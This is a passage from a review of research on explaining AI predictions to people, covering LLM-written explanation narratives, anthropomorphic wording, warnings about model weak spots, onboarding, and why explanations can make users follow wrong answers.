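Errors like this are easy to check against the record. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) used a language model to extract three claims about each input variable from a narrative: its rank in importance, whether it raised or lowered the prediction, and its value. They compared these claims with the original table. Four language models, all from 2024, got the direction right at least 96% of the time and the rank between 82% and 91% of the time. Narratives that the researchers wrote themselves also contained errors, so human-written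 narratives are not a perfect standard.

The reasons behind the scores are harder to explain. SHAP might show that a football team's many fouls lowered the predicted chance that one of its players would win the best player award, but it does not show why. The prompt asked the language model to suggest a reason, and in one example the narrative added that people generally don't appreciate aggressive play. This reason is plausible, but it comes from the language model's general knowledge of football. The prediction model may have picked up a different pattern, for instance that teams commit more fouls when they are losing. A reader can't tell which parts of the text come from the scores and which are guesses.

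Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues then reversed the scores, so that goals appeared to lower a team's chances and failed classes appeared to improve a student's. A language model that reported the table would have given the original direction by mistake about 4% of the time. The four models gave it in 15% to 31% of cases, replacing some of the strange claims with ones that most people would expect. In the student data, this happened most often with the number of past failures, perhaps because it is hard to explain why failing classes would help.

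This is a serious weakness in an explanation, because a strange score is often the most important thing to report. If a network has learned from faulty data that failed classes predict success, a narrative that reverses the direction without saying so hides the problem from the network's users. However, the researchers had faked the strange scores, and it is not unreasonable for a language model to treat an absurd table as a misprint. Newer models may also follow the table more closely.

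Bad reasons are also hard to detect automatically. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried perplexity, which measures how unlikely a sentence is according to a language model. It worked when they altered sentences by hand to make them unreasonable. But when language models wrote narratives from the reversed scores, the added reasons did not consistently have higher perplexity, because the models gave plausible-sounding reasons for the false claims.

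Checks on ranks, directions and values have improved. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a system in which one language model writes the narrative, another extracts its claims, and a simple program compares them with the scores. If they don't match, the first model revises the text. With the best combination of model and method, three rounds reduced the number of unfaithful narratives by 90%. But the program checks only ranks, directions and values, so a narrative can pass even if every sentence contains an invented reason.

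The language model can also treat people differently when the prediction model does not. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) studied narratives that five language models wrote about unfavourable predictions on credit, work and education. The prediction models had no access to protected characteristics such as sex, age or race. Some prompts to the language models included these characteristics, some left them out, and some swapped them, for example by changing a woman to a man and keeping everything else the same.

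When the prompt included the protected characteristic, the language models explained less to some groups that have faced discrimination or that people associate with worse outcomes, or described them more negatively. The characteristic had played no part in the prediction, so the difference came from the language model. Leaving it out of the prompt mostly removed the difference but did not stop false statements. Those arose from other details in the records, which are unevenly spread across groups, and preventing them required a more accurate language model. A person who has been refused a loan may base an appeal mainly on such a text, so an omission or a false reason can harm them.

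### Descriptions of what a model "wants"

Stories usually have a character with aims, and in a story about a model, the model easily becomes that character. "The chatbot wanted Dana's approval, so it apologised" is shorter and livelier than an account of how training strengthened the model's tendency to agree. Critics worry that such anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities and traits to a machine, leads people to overestimate what AI systems can do. Even the common term "hallucination" for a false statement by a language model may suggest that the model perceives things.

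Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether anthropomorphic wording changes people's views of AI. They analysed data from 815 people in the United States, most of whom read seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of the articles used anthropomorphic wording and half did not. For example, one version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions on topics such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers.

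The researchers analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, so they can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on one, which asked whether AI will match human teachers.

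The participants' views could change. After reading articles about severe dangers from AI, another 97 people had a worse opinion of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. People seem to respond more to what a text claims about AI than to whether it describes AI with verbs normally used for people. Hou and colleagues note, however, that the effect of wording could build up over years, which a single session can't show.

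Their questions were also about AI in general, so the results don't show whether anthropomorphic language affects how well people predict a particular model. It could affect their predictions when two descriptions of the same behaviour suggest different outcomes. For example, a reader who believes that the invented chatbot wants approval might expect it to give way more often to an angry user than to a polite one, while a reader who knows only that training strengthened its tendency to agree has less reason to expect a difference. An experiment could give each description to a separate group, show both groups the same conversations, and ask them to predict the chatbot's replies to new users, some angry and some polite.

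## Does telling people where a model fails help them decide when to rely on it?

Users who have no description of a model have to judge it from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how they do this. It defines a human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), as a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that model f will answer question x correctly, after seeing its answer to a different question x′.

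They explain why this matters with two imaginary models. One can answer only arithmetic questions. The other can also answer questions on multivariable calculus, but not on the easier single-variable kind. The second model is more capable, but a user who sees it handle hard mathematics may trust it with all three subjects. If the user asks the same number of questions on each, a third of the answers will be wrong. The weaker model will make no mistakes if its user knows to rely on it only for arithmetic.

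To measure the function, the researchers collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 benchmark tasks, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would lead people to revise their estimates. BERT predicted that people would do so after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones.

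Vafa and colleagues then compared BERT's predictions of people's beliefs with the performance of eight language models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. But when the scoring reflected a user who needs to be 99% sure before using a model, GPT-4 came last with 0.379. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

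The difference between models in the second comparison is very small, since the highest score was 0.392. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much confidence people would have in the model's wrong answers. By a rough calculation, that confidence was a little over 60% for every model, so misplaced confidence was a problem with small models as well as large ones. Also, BERT predicted the beliefs from a single earlier answer. The models all date from 2023 or before, and newer models would get more of these questions right, so the scores may not apply to them.

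More experience with a model may not be enough to correct such beliefs. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people overestimated how well AI agents would perform compared with themselves. They also expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against this.

### Warnings about weak spots

If people don't work out a model's weaknesses by themselves, developers could describe those weaknesses to them. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, using "behaviour descriptions" that state how well an AI performs on a particular group of cases.

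The experiment had 225 participants and three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw both the answers and behaviour descriptions. The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors. Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only 3 of the 10 cases from two types it handled poorly. The descriptions appeared beside those 10 cases and included warnings, for example that the AI was only 20% accurate on that type.

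| Task | Weak groups | Accuracy with AI and warnings, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points higher (p < .001) |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | About 8 points higher (p = .048) |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |

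These comparisons are with people who had no AI. Warnings did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the tasks compared with the AI's answers alone, so the evidence for the warnings themselves is weaker than it appears from the table. With satellite images, people working alone were already right about 90% of the time and could spot the AI's errors without help.

The warning helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people who had no AI, because they accepted its mistakes. People who also saw the warning avoided this loss, because it identified the two species the AI confused and so they knew what to check.

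Cabrera and colleagues also argue that the warnings made people rely more on the AI for ordinary cases, where it was usually right. That would be reasonable, since an AI seems safer when its errors are confined to known kinds of cases. With the hotel reviews, the AI's answers alone raised accuracy on ordinary cases by about 14 points, and the answers with warnings raised it by about 21. But the difference between these gains was not statistically significant, and each group had only about 25 people.

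Warnings did not help people with the reviews in the weak groups, even though they could have done better by reversing the AI's answers. A review is either fake or genuine, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a warning appeared and accepted it otherwise would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right, compared with 22 for someone who always accepted it. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know whether to override the AI. People may find it strange to work out the right answer from an AI that is usually wrong.

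The warnings may also have helped more in this experiment than they would in a product whose developer reported its accuracy honestly. Participants with the AI were told at the start that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of the cases they saw, and the warnings partly corrected that figure. The warnings didn't change how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

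### How to find the weak spots and teach them

Cabrera and colleagues chose the weak groups themselves, but the developer of a real model has to find them. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a program searches for groups of cases in which people rely on a model too much or too little. People then learn about these groups in a training session called onboarding. The method has five steps:

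1. People do the task without the AI and then with it, but with no training. This shows how accurate they are alone and when they choose to use the AI's answer.
2. For each case, the program works out what the person should have done. They should use the AI's answer if they were wrong alone and the AI was right. If the AI did no better than they did, they should ignore it.
3. The program represents each case as a point in a space where similar cases lie close together. It searches this space for regions in which one piece of advice, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would prevent the most errors. A region must not be too large or too small, and the same advice should suit most of its cases.
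4. A language model describes each region in words, using examples from inside and outside it. The program then looks for cases that the description gets wrong, and the language model revises it.
5. People learn about one region at a time. They try an example with the AI's answer in view, and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then see the description of the region, the advice, how accurate people and the AI are there, and more examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons in which they made a mistake.

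The program measures the value of a region in step 3 by comparing people's present habits with the new advice:

gain = errors in the region with present habits − errors in the region if people follow the advice

So teaching people about a region where the AI often fails doesn't help if they already ignore the AI there. A simple list of the AI's failures would still include that region.

Step 4 matters because a description can fit every case in a region and still be too broad. In one example, the region contains night-time pictures of motorways without cars. The language model first described it as motorways at night in clear, rainy or snowy weather. It omitted the absence of cars because its input captions mentioned cars only when there were some. A picture of a busy city street at night, which resembled the description but lay outside the region, helped the model correct the description.

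The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road pictures with the help of an image-recognition network. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with the help of GPT-3.5, which also gave a one-sentence explanation of each answer. The table shows the average accuracy.

| | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
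| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and advice on screen, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI after lessons, with advice on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |

For traffic lights, the lessons improved accuracy by 5.4 points, a significant difference after correction for multiple tests (p = .042). The comparison group had already read a summary of the AI's accuracy, including that it was right on 90% of pictures with more than five traffic lights but only 62% of those with one to four. The lessons therefore seem to have taught people something the summary did not.

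It is less clear which part of the lessons produced the gain. Another group practised with feedback on examples from regions that an older method had found, but saw no descriptions. They scored 80.4%, not significantly better than the group with no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that practice alone doesn't explain the gain. But with about 50 people per group, the 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of lesson could easily be due to chance.

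For the multiple-choice questions, the lessons made no significant difference (p = .792). The researchers think this is probably because GPT-3.5 was much more accurate than the participants, and because its explanations often included expressions of uncertainty, which already showed people when to be careful.

Teaching people where a model is weak is most useful when they do better than the model in some recognisable group of cases. Suppose a person gets 90% of daytime pictures and 66% of night-time pictures right, while a model gets 66% and 90%. If there are equally many of both, each is right 78% of the time, but a person who uses the model only for night-time pictures is right 90% of the time. Now suppose the person gets 60% of science questions and 46% of law questions right, while the model gets 80% and 66%. The person does best by always following the model, because it is better at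 both subjects, and a lesson on which subject the model is weaker at can't improve on that.

On-screen advice did not reliably help in either task. On the multiple-choice questions, people who saw the advice but had no lessons took about 6 seconds longer per question than people who saw no advice. They also scored 5 points lower, though this difference was not significant after correction (p = .101). So warnings that told people exactly what to do might not have fixed the problem with the fake reviews.

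### Guidelines or examples

Lessons can also present general guidelines without examples, or examples without guidelines. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) compared the two approaches. They wanted people to learn from a model how to spot fake hotel reviews, then do it without the model. The model, a simple weighted formula, was right 86% of the time.

Some participants read guidelines from scientific papers, for instance that fake reviews contain more superlatives and fewer details about the room. Others worked through ten examples, chosen at random or by one of two selection methods. They guessed whether each review was fake, then saw the right answer and the model's prediction, with highlights on the words that had most influenced the prediction. Another group received both guidelines and examples, and a control group received neither. Each of the 480 participants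 then judged 20 new reviews without help.

Accuracy was about 60% with every kind of tutorial. Only the guidelines and the random examples were significantly better than having no tutorial, and the tutorials did not differ significantly from one another, even when the examples were carefully selected instead of random. People liked the tutorial that combined guidelines with examples more, and 90% of those who received it found it useful, but it did not make them significantly more accurate than guidelines or examples alone.

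Interviews with 16 students suggest why the gains were so small. All eight who had read guidelines remembered a couple of them but found the list too long to memorise. Of the 12 who had seen selected examples, seven relied on memorised words or patterns, such as "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. The model had learned this pattern because people who invent a hotel stay tend to name the city instead of particular places. The highlighting did not show that reason, and all 12 were confused about why some words counted as signs of a fake.

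The tutorials also prepared people poorly for working with the model because they never showed it failing. It had classified all ten examples correctly because they came from its training data. In a second experiment, another 480 people took the combined tutorial, and most then had some help from the model when judging the reviews. Their accuracy rose to around 70% at best. Some of them could see the model's predictions and knew that it was about 86% accurate, so they would have done better by accepting every prediction. A tutorial that included some of the model's errors, in proportion to how often they occur, might have given people a better idea of when to disagree with it.

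### General warnings before use

The descriptions that helped people with the woodpeckers were about particular cases, but companies more often give users a general notice before they start using a model. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested such notices in a preregistered experiment, meaning they published their hypotheses before collecting the data. A representative sample of 418 people in the UK each saw 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was cancerous, and rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

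Before they started, participants saw one of five introductions:

- no examples
- two examples of confident predictions
- two examples of unconfident predictions
- one example of each
- one example of each, and a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture can greatly change the prediction

The researchers expected the last of these, which revealed the model's limitations, to bring people's trust closest to the model's actual performance. They also expected trust to become better calibrated with experience.

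The researchers consider the first hypothesis partly confirmed. People who learned about the limitations rated their trust in the predictions at 73% on average, compared with 67% for people who saw no examples. This may be because people trust a system more when its developer is open about its faults. The two groups also differed in how closely their ratings matched some measures of the model's performance.

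But this comparison can't show that the warning was responsible, because the group with the lower rating also saw no examples. A fairer comparison is with people who saw the same kinds of example without the demonstration, and their average trust of 71% was not significantly different. Average trust also doesn't show whether the warning helped participants tell wrong predictions from right ones. It may not have, because knowing that a blurred photograph can mislead a model doesn't help much when the photograph is sharp.

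The second hypothesis failed, since calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising, because only the researchers knew the true diagnoses, so participants who saw that the model was unsure still had no way to learn whether it was wrong.

Ventura and colleagues also found that the particular cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. They conclude that experience matters more than advance information. But some of this difference comes from the measure itself. If everybody rates their trust at 70% whatever they see, the ratings of those who see more errors will be further from the model's performance. The experiment also measured only ratings, so it doesn't show whether any introduction would help people make better decisions about their skin.

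### First impressions

The order in which people see a model's successes and failures may affect their opinion of it, which wouldn't happen if they simply counted them. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier work, including an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2021), as evidence that early impressions can anchor people's later beliefs about a system and how much they rely on it.

Their own results show no such effect. People who first saw two confident predictions did not differ in trust or calibration from those who first saw two unconfident ones. But an unconfident prediction can still be correct, and two examples may be too few to leave a lasting impression. An early error could influence people more than an early success if they revise their beliefs more often after wrong answers, as BERT predicted for Vafa and colleagues' participants.

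In ordinary use, whether people see a model's mistakes early or late is a matter of luck. If a model makes a certain kind of serious mistake in one use out of 50, about two thirds of new users will get through their first 20 uses without seeing it (0.98²⁰ = 0.67). With behaviour descriptions, they can know about it from the start. In an exploratory analysis of the bird and satellite tasks, Cabrera and colleagues found that people with descriptions did better on the earliest cases, while people who saw only the AI's answers needed time to notice where it tended to fail.

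## Why do explanations make people follow wrong answers, and what reduces it?

In several experiments, explanations led people to accept more of a model's answers, including wrong ones. Explanations should help people reject wrong answers, because the reasons given for a wrong answer ought to look wrong. Users need that help even if they have a description of the model's weak spots, which can warn them to be careful with woodpeckers but doesn't tell them which answers about woodpeckers are wrong.

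### What the main experiments found

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people classify reviews of books and beers as positive or negative, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI assisting them was about as accurate as they were. This matters because, when an AI is far more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it will raise their accuracy. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, such as highlights on the words that supported the answer. People did better with the AI than alone, but adding explanations to the confidence scores did not make them more accurate. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

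*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed the data on reviews. Across four kinds of explanation and both kinds of review, the effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), a smaller study, tested whether confidence scores or explanations help people tell a model's good predictions from its bad ones. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the relevant conditions, they then saw a model's prediction and, if it differed from theirs, chose between the two. The model was right 75% of the time, and people alone about 65%.

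When people could see the model's confidence, they switched to its prediction more often if the confidence was above 80%. People who saw only the prediction switched about equally often at every confidence level. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the confidence scores with charts of SHAP values, reasoning that if the model was unsure, no bar would stand out and people would be more careful. But people who saw the charts also switched about equally often at every confidence level. Only nine people saw the charts, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

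The confidence scores did not improve accuracy either, although they helped people decide when to rely on the model. People were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so someone who rejected a low-confidence prediction usually had no better answer.

An explanation can also make a model easier to predict and its errors harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a weighted formula. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. People who saw the weights were better at predicting the formula's output when it used only two input variables. They did not follow the formula more closely overall, but they were worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as one with more bathrooms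 than bedrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers overloaded people, who then paid less attention to the apartment itself.

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, found no general gain in accuracy from adding explanations to an AI's predictions. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people performed better with an AI that explained its predictions than with no AI, but not significantly better than with an AI that gave only predictions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Explanations can still change how often people follow wrong answers, even if their average effect on accuracy is near zero.

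Researchers have three main accounts of why explanations make people follow wrong answers. People may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. They may find the explanation too much work to check. Or the explanation may add nothing to what they already know. All three accounts could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

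If people respond to the mere presence of an explanation, a meaningless one should also change their decisions. Guo and colleagues' other reanalysis offers a test, using an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with help from a model. Some people saw words highlighted by LIME, some saw similar reviews, and some saw random words highlighted.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy over no explanation | 95% confidence interval |
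|---|---|---|
| Highlights from LIME | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Random highlights | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

Random highlights carry no information about whether a review is fake, yet they helped people nearly as much as real highlights did. This is probably because they made people follow the model more. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%, so following it more often was bound to help. They add that the explanations in that experiment made people more likely to accept the model's predictions, whether right or wrong. Following the model more often would not have helped if it had been no more accurate than its users.

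A hiring experiment also supports this account. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate how well six job applicants fitted a post. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a rating from a simulated AI, which was accurate for three applicants and far too low for the other three. Half also saw a bar chart of how five facts, such as the final grade, had affected the rating.

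The charts for the low ratings contained visible mistakes. One showed an applicant's grade and English lowering her rating, although her CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. People with charts stayed closer to the low ratings than people without them, even though the researchers had expected such contradictions to alert people. When the ratings were accurate, the charts had little effect. People with charts also rated their understanding of the system about half a point higher on a five-point scale.

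But the charts gave people five false reasons as well as an impression of competence, so the reasons themselves may have persuaded them. The account also can't explain why reliance sometimes stays the same. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues found that explanations made ten clinicians more confident in their own estimates but did not significantly change their trust in the model or their reliance on it.

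### The effort of checking

The second account treats overreliance as a choice about effort. People given an AI's answer can accept it, check the explanation, or do the task themselves. Accepting takes the least effort, so people will check only if checking is easy enough and a mistake matters enough.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to find the exit of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI. One kind of explanation showed the AI's path through the maze as a line, so people could check a suggestion by following the line to see whether it crossed a wall.

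The explanation made little difference to overreliance in easy mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. It reduced overreliance in hard mazes, because following the explanation's line was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were harder to check helped less. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when they could earn more for a right answer.

Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time and each mistake costs the user 50 cents. If checking catches every mistake, it saves an average of 10 cents per answer (0.2 × 50). A user who values the effort of checking at 4 cents will check, but one who values it at 15 cents will accept the answers unread. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, checking saves just 1 cent per answer, and the first user will stop checking too. People may therefore check least when an AI is very accurate, and so miss its rare mistakes.

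This account fits much of the earlier evidence. In the food experiments, people could notice some of the AI's errors just by glancing at the example pictures. To check the hiring charts, people had to compare five bars with a CV, which is most of the work of assessing the applicant. Most SHAP charts are even harder to check, because there is nothing on the screen to compare with a score of +0.3 for schooling.

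The mazes were an unusually favourable case, though, because anyone can see that a line crossing a wall must be wrong. Explanations of loan decisions seldom contain such clear evidence of a mistake.

### What an explanation adds

The third account concerns information. Guo and colleagues propose measuring an explanation by how much it could improve decisions. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each piece of information goes with each outcome, and who always makes the choice with the best expected result. R is the average score this decision-maker would get with a given set of information. The value of an explanation to a particular person is then:

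value = R(the person's own decision and the explanation) − R(the person's own decision alone)

In an invented example, a factory's model has flagged 100 circuit boards as faulty, of which 70 are faulty and 30 are sound. An inspector scraps or passes each board and scores a point for each right decision. The model sometimes reacts to dust. A heat map, which marks the part of a picture that most influenced the model, highlights dust on 24 of the boards, of which 20 are sound and 4 are faulty.

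| What the inspector does | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Scraps every flagged board | 70 |
| Passes the 24 dusty boards, scraps the rest | 20 + 66 = 86 |
| Passes half of the dusty boards, scraps the rest | 10 + 68 = 78 |

The heat map can add up to 86 − 70 = 16 points for an inspector who would otherwise scrap everything. It adds nothing for an inspector who already spots the dust and passes those boards, because her own decisions contain the same information. A third inspector acts on the heat map for only half of the dusty boards, so he gains 8 of the 16 points. Guo and colleagues call people's actual gain the behavioural value, and compare it with the value an ideal decision-maker could get. A small gain can mean that the explanation added little useful information or that people did not use it, and these problems need different solutions.

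The same arithmetic shows how an empty explanation can do harm. Suppose the model instead attaches the same sentence to every flagged board, saying that the board differs from a sound one. Because the sentence never changes, its value is zero. But if it reassures the inspector who used to look for dust, and she starts scrapping everything, her score falls from 86 to 70.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation derived only from the input and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who has both. The dust was already in the picture, so an ideal inspector would not need the heat map. Such an explanation can help only because people don't extract everything from the input themselves, so it is most useful when the input contains something important that people tend to miss.

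The results for book and beer reviews fit this account. Guo and colleagues estimate that the explanations added almost nothing to what people's own decisions already contained, which is plausible because most people can tell whether a review is positive by reading it. For fake hotel reviews, where people alone did little better than guessing, the real highlights and the similar reviews added information. But random highlights added none and still raised accuracy by 7 points, so new information can't account for most of the gain. Guo and colleagues made these estimates after the experiments, so a stronger test would be to estimate an explanation's value first and then predict whether it will help.

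Researchers disagree about whether an explanation must let people check an answer in order to help them. Fok and Weld (2024) argue that explanations rarely help people outdo an AI because they rarely let people check its answers. Guo and colleagues object that information can help without revealing the answer. For example, a notice that a model is often wrong does not show which answers are wrong, but it may lead a doctor to rely more on her own examination of the patient. This objection is sound, but it applies only when people have other knowledge to draw on, which Zhang and colleagues' participants mostly lacked.

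### Explanations that helped people catch errors

Some explanations help people overrule an AI when it is wrong. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which people did the kind of work they do in their jobs. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. In the other, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's estimate, from 0 to 100, of how likely a problem was. Half also saw a heat map of the suspicious area.

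| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of problem cases that people identified and the share of sound cases that they passed.)

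The factory result is what explanations are supposed to achieve. With heat maps, workers followed more of the AI's right predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones. They still took about five seconds a picture, and nearly three quarters of them did better than the AI alone.

The radiologists also became more accurate, but they overruled fewer of the AI's wrong predictions. They improved because they followed it more often when it was right, much as in the experiments where explanations make people follow an AI more whether it is right or wrong. So only the factory experiment is evidence that heat maps reduce overreliance, and the AI made very few errors in it. Judging by its reported accuracy, it misclassified roughly five of the 200 boards, and roughly five of the 50 X-rays. Other errors might have been harder to spot.

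The nature of the task probably explains the result better than the workers' expertise does. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online, heat maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the workers. Workers had a picture of a faultless board for comparison, so when the heat map marked a spot, they could see almost at once whether a component was missing. Without the heat map, they had to search the whole board, which took more effort, and they could easily miss details that the map would have marked.

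An X-ray is harder to check this way. A heat map can direct a radiologist to a shadow, but she still has to judge whether the shadow is a lesion. In a similar ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues, clinicians estimated a fetus's age from a scan, first alone, then with a neural network's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation compared parts of the scan with parts of scans from the network's training data. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second drop was not significant (p = .6).

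Some clinicians did worse with explanations than without. Age and experience did not predict who would benefit, but those who later called the explanations helpful had usually improved. On average, clinicians with explanations would have done better by copying the network, whose error was 9.4 days. Underreliance (not relying on the network when it was better than they were) was more than twice as common among them as overreliance (relying on it when it was worse). For most of them, a method for reducing overreliance would therefore have addressed the wrong problem.

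### Asking people to answer first

If people accept an AI's answers because checking takes effort, a designer can try to make them think before they accept. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing. Participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait before its answer appeared, or ask for the answer if they wanted it. The 199 participants were trying to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient.

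Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's answer and explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so these designs may be less helpful to people who are less inclined to think an answer through.

A more recent study, *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite effect. In it, 298 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Half gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and half saw the AI's answer immediately. Some people in each half also saw the three facts that best supported the AI's answer.

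People who answered first accepted significantly more of the AI's wrong answers (p = .001). The estimated effect would raise a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer to about 61%. They also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to a second opinion. The explanations had no significant effect on overreliance.

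The AI was wrong about only four of the 15 students, so the result could depend on those four cases. Participants also had little reason to resist the AI, because they didn't learn whether their answers were right and their answers had no consequences. Even so, designers can't assume that asking people for an answer first will reduce overreliance. The effect may depend on how sure people are of that answer. Someone who has guessed at a student's future may be more open to correction than someone who has looked up the carbohydrates in a meal and so has a reason to keep their answer.

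### Showing evidence instead of an argument

An explanation usually argues for the AI's answer. Another approach is to show people the evidence behind the answer and let them judge it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed eight factual claims, such as one that a windmill never produces as much energy as it takes to build. A language model had judged each claim true or false, and was wrong about half of them. Participants chose between using its verdict and doing more research. They could open two documents that the model had used, without leaving the page.

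One group saw only the verdict and a percentage for the model's certainty. A second group also saw a prose explanation of the verdict, and a third also saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. People used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used the verdicts. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can see the evidence.

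However, every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show that evidence was the reason. "Do more research" was also an easy choice, because nobody had to do it. At work, the research might take an hour, and people might use more wrong verdicts to avoid it.

The explanations discouraged people from looking at the evidence. Without explanations, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. A summary is quicker to read than two documents, but it comes from the model whose verdict is in doubt. An interface could show the documents first, or the explanation could quote the relevant passage so that people can check it there.

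Evidence takes time to read and can mislead too. Participants spent about half an hour on eight claims. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some people then judged a document by whether it contained statistics. The researchers told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable, but in ordinary use somebody has to check their reliability.

### Changing the explanation with the user's trust

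The same explanation could help a person who trusts an AI too little and harm one who trusts it too much. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested an assistant that takes this into account. One group of participants answered science questions, and a group of doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the assistant's answer and confidence, made a final decision and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

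Doctors' trust in the assistant predicted their next decision. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

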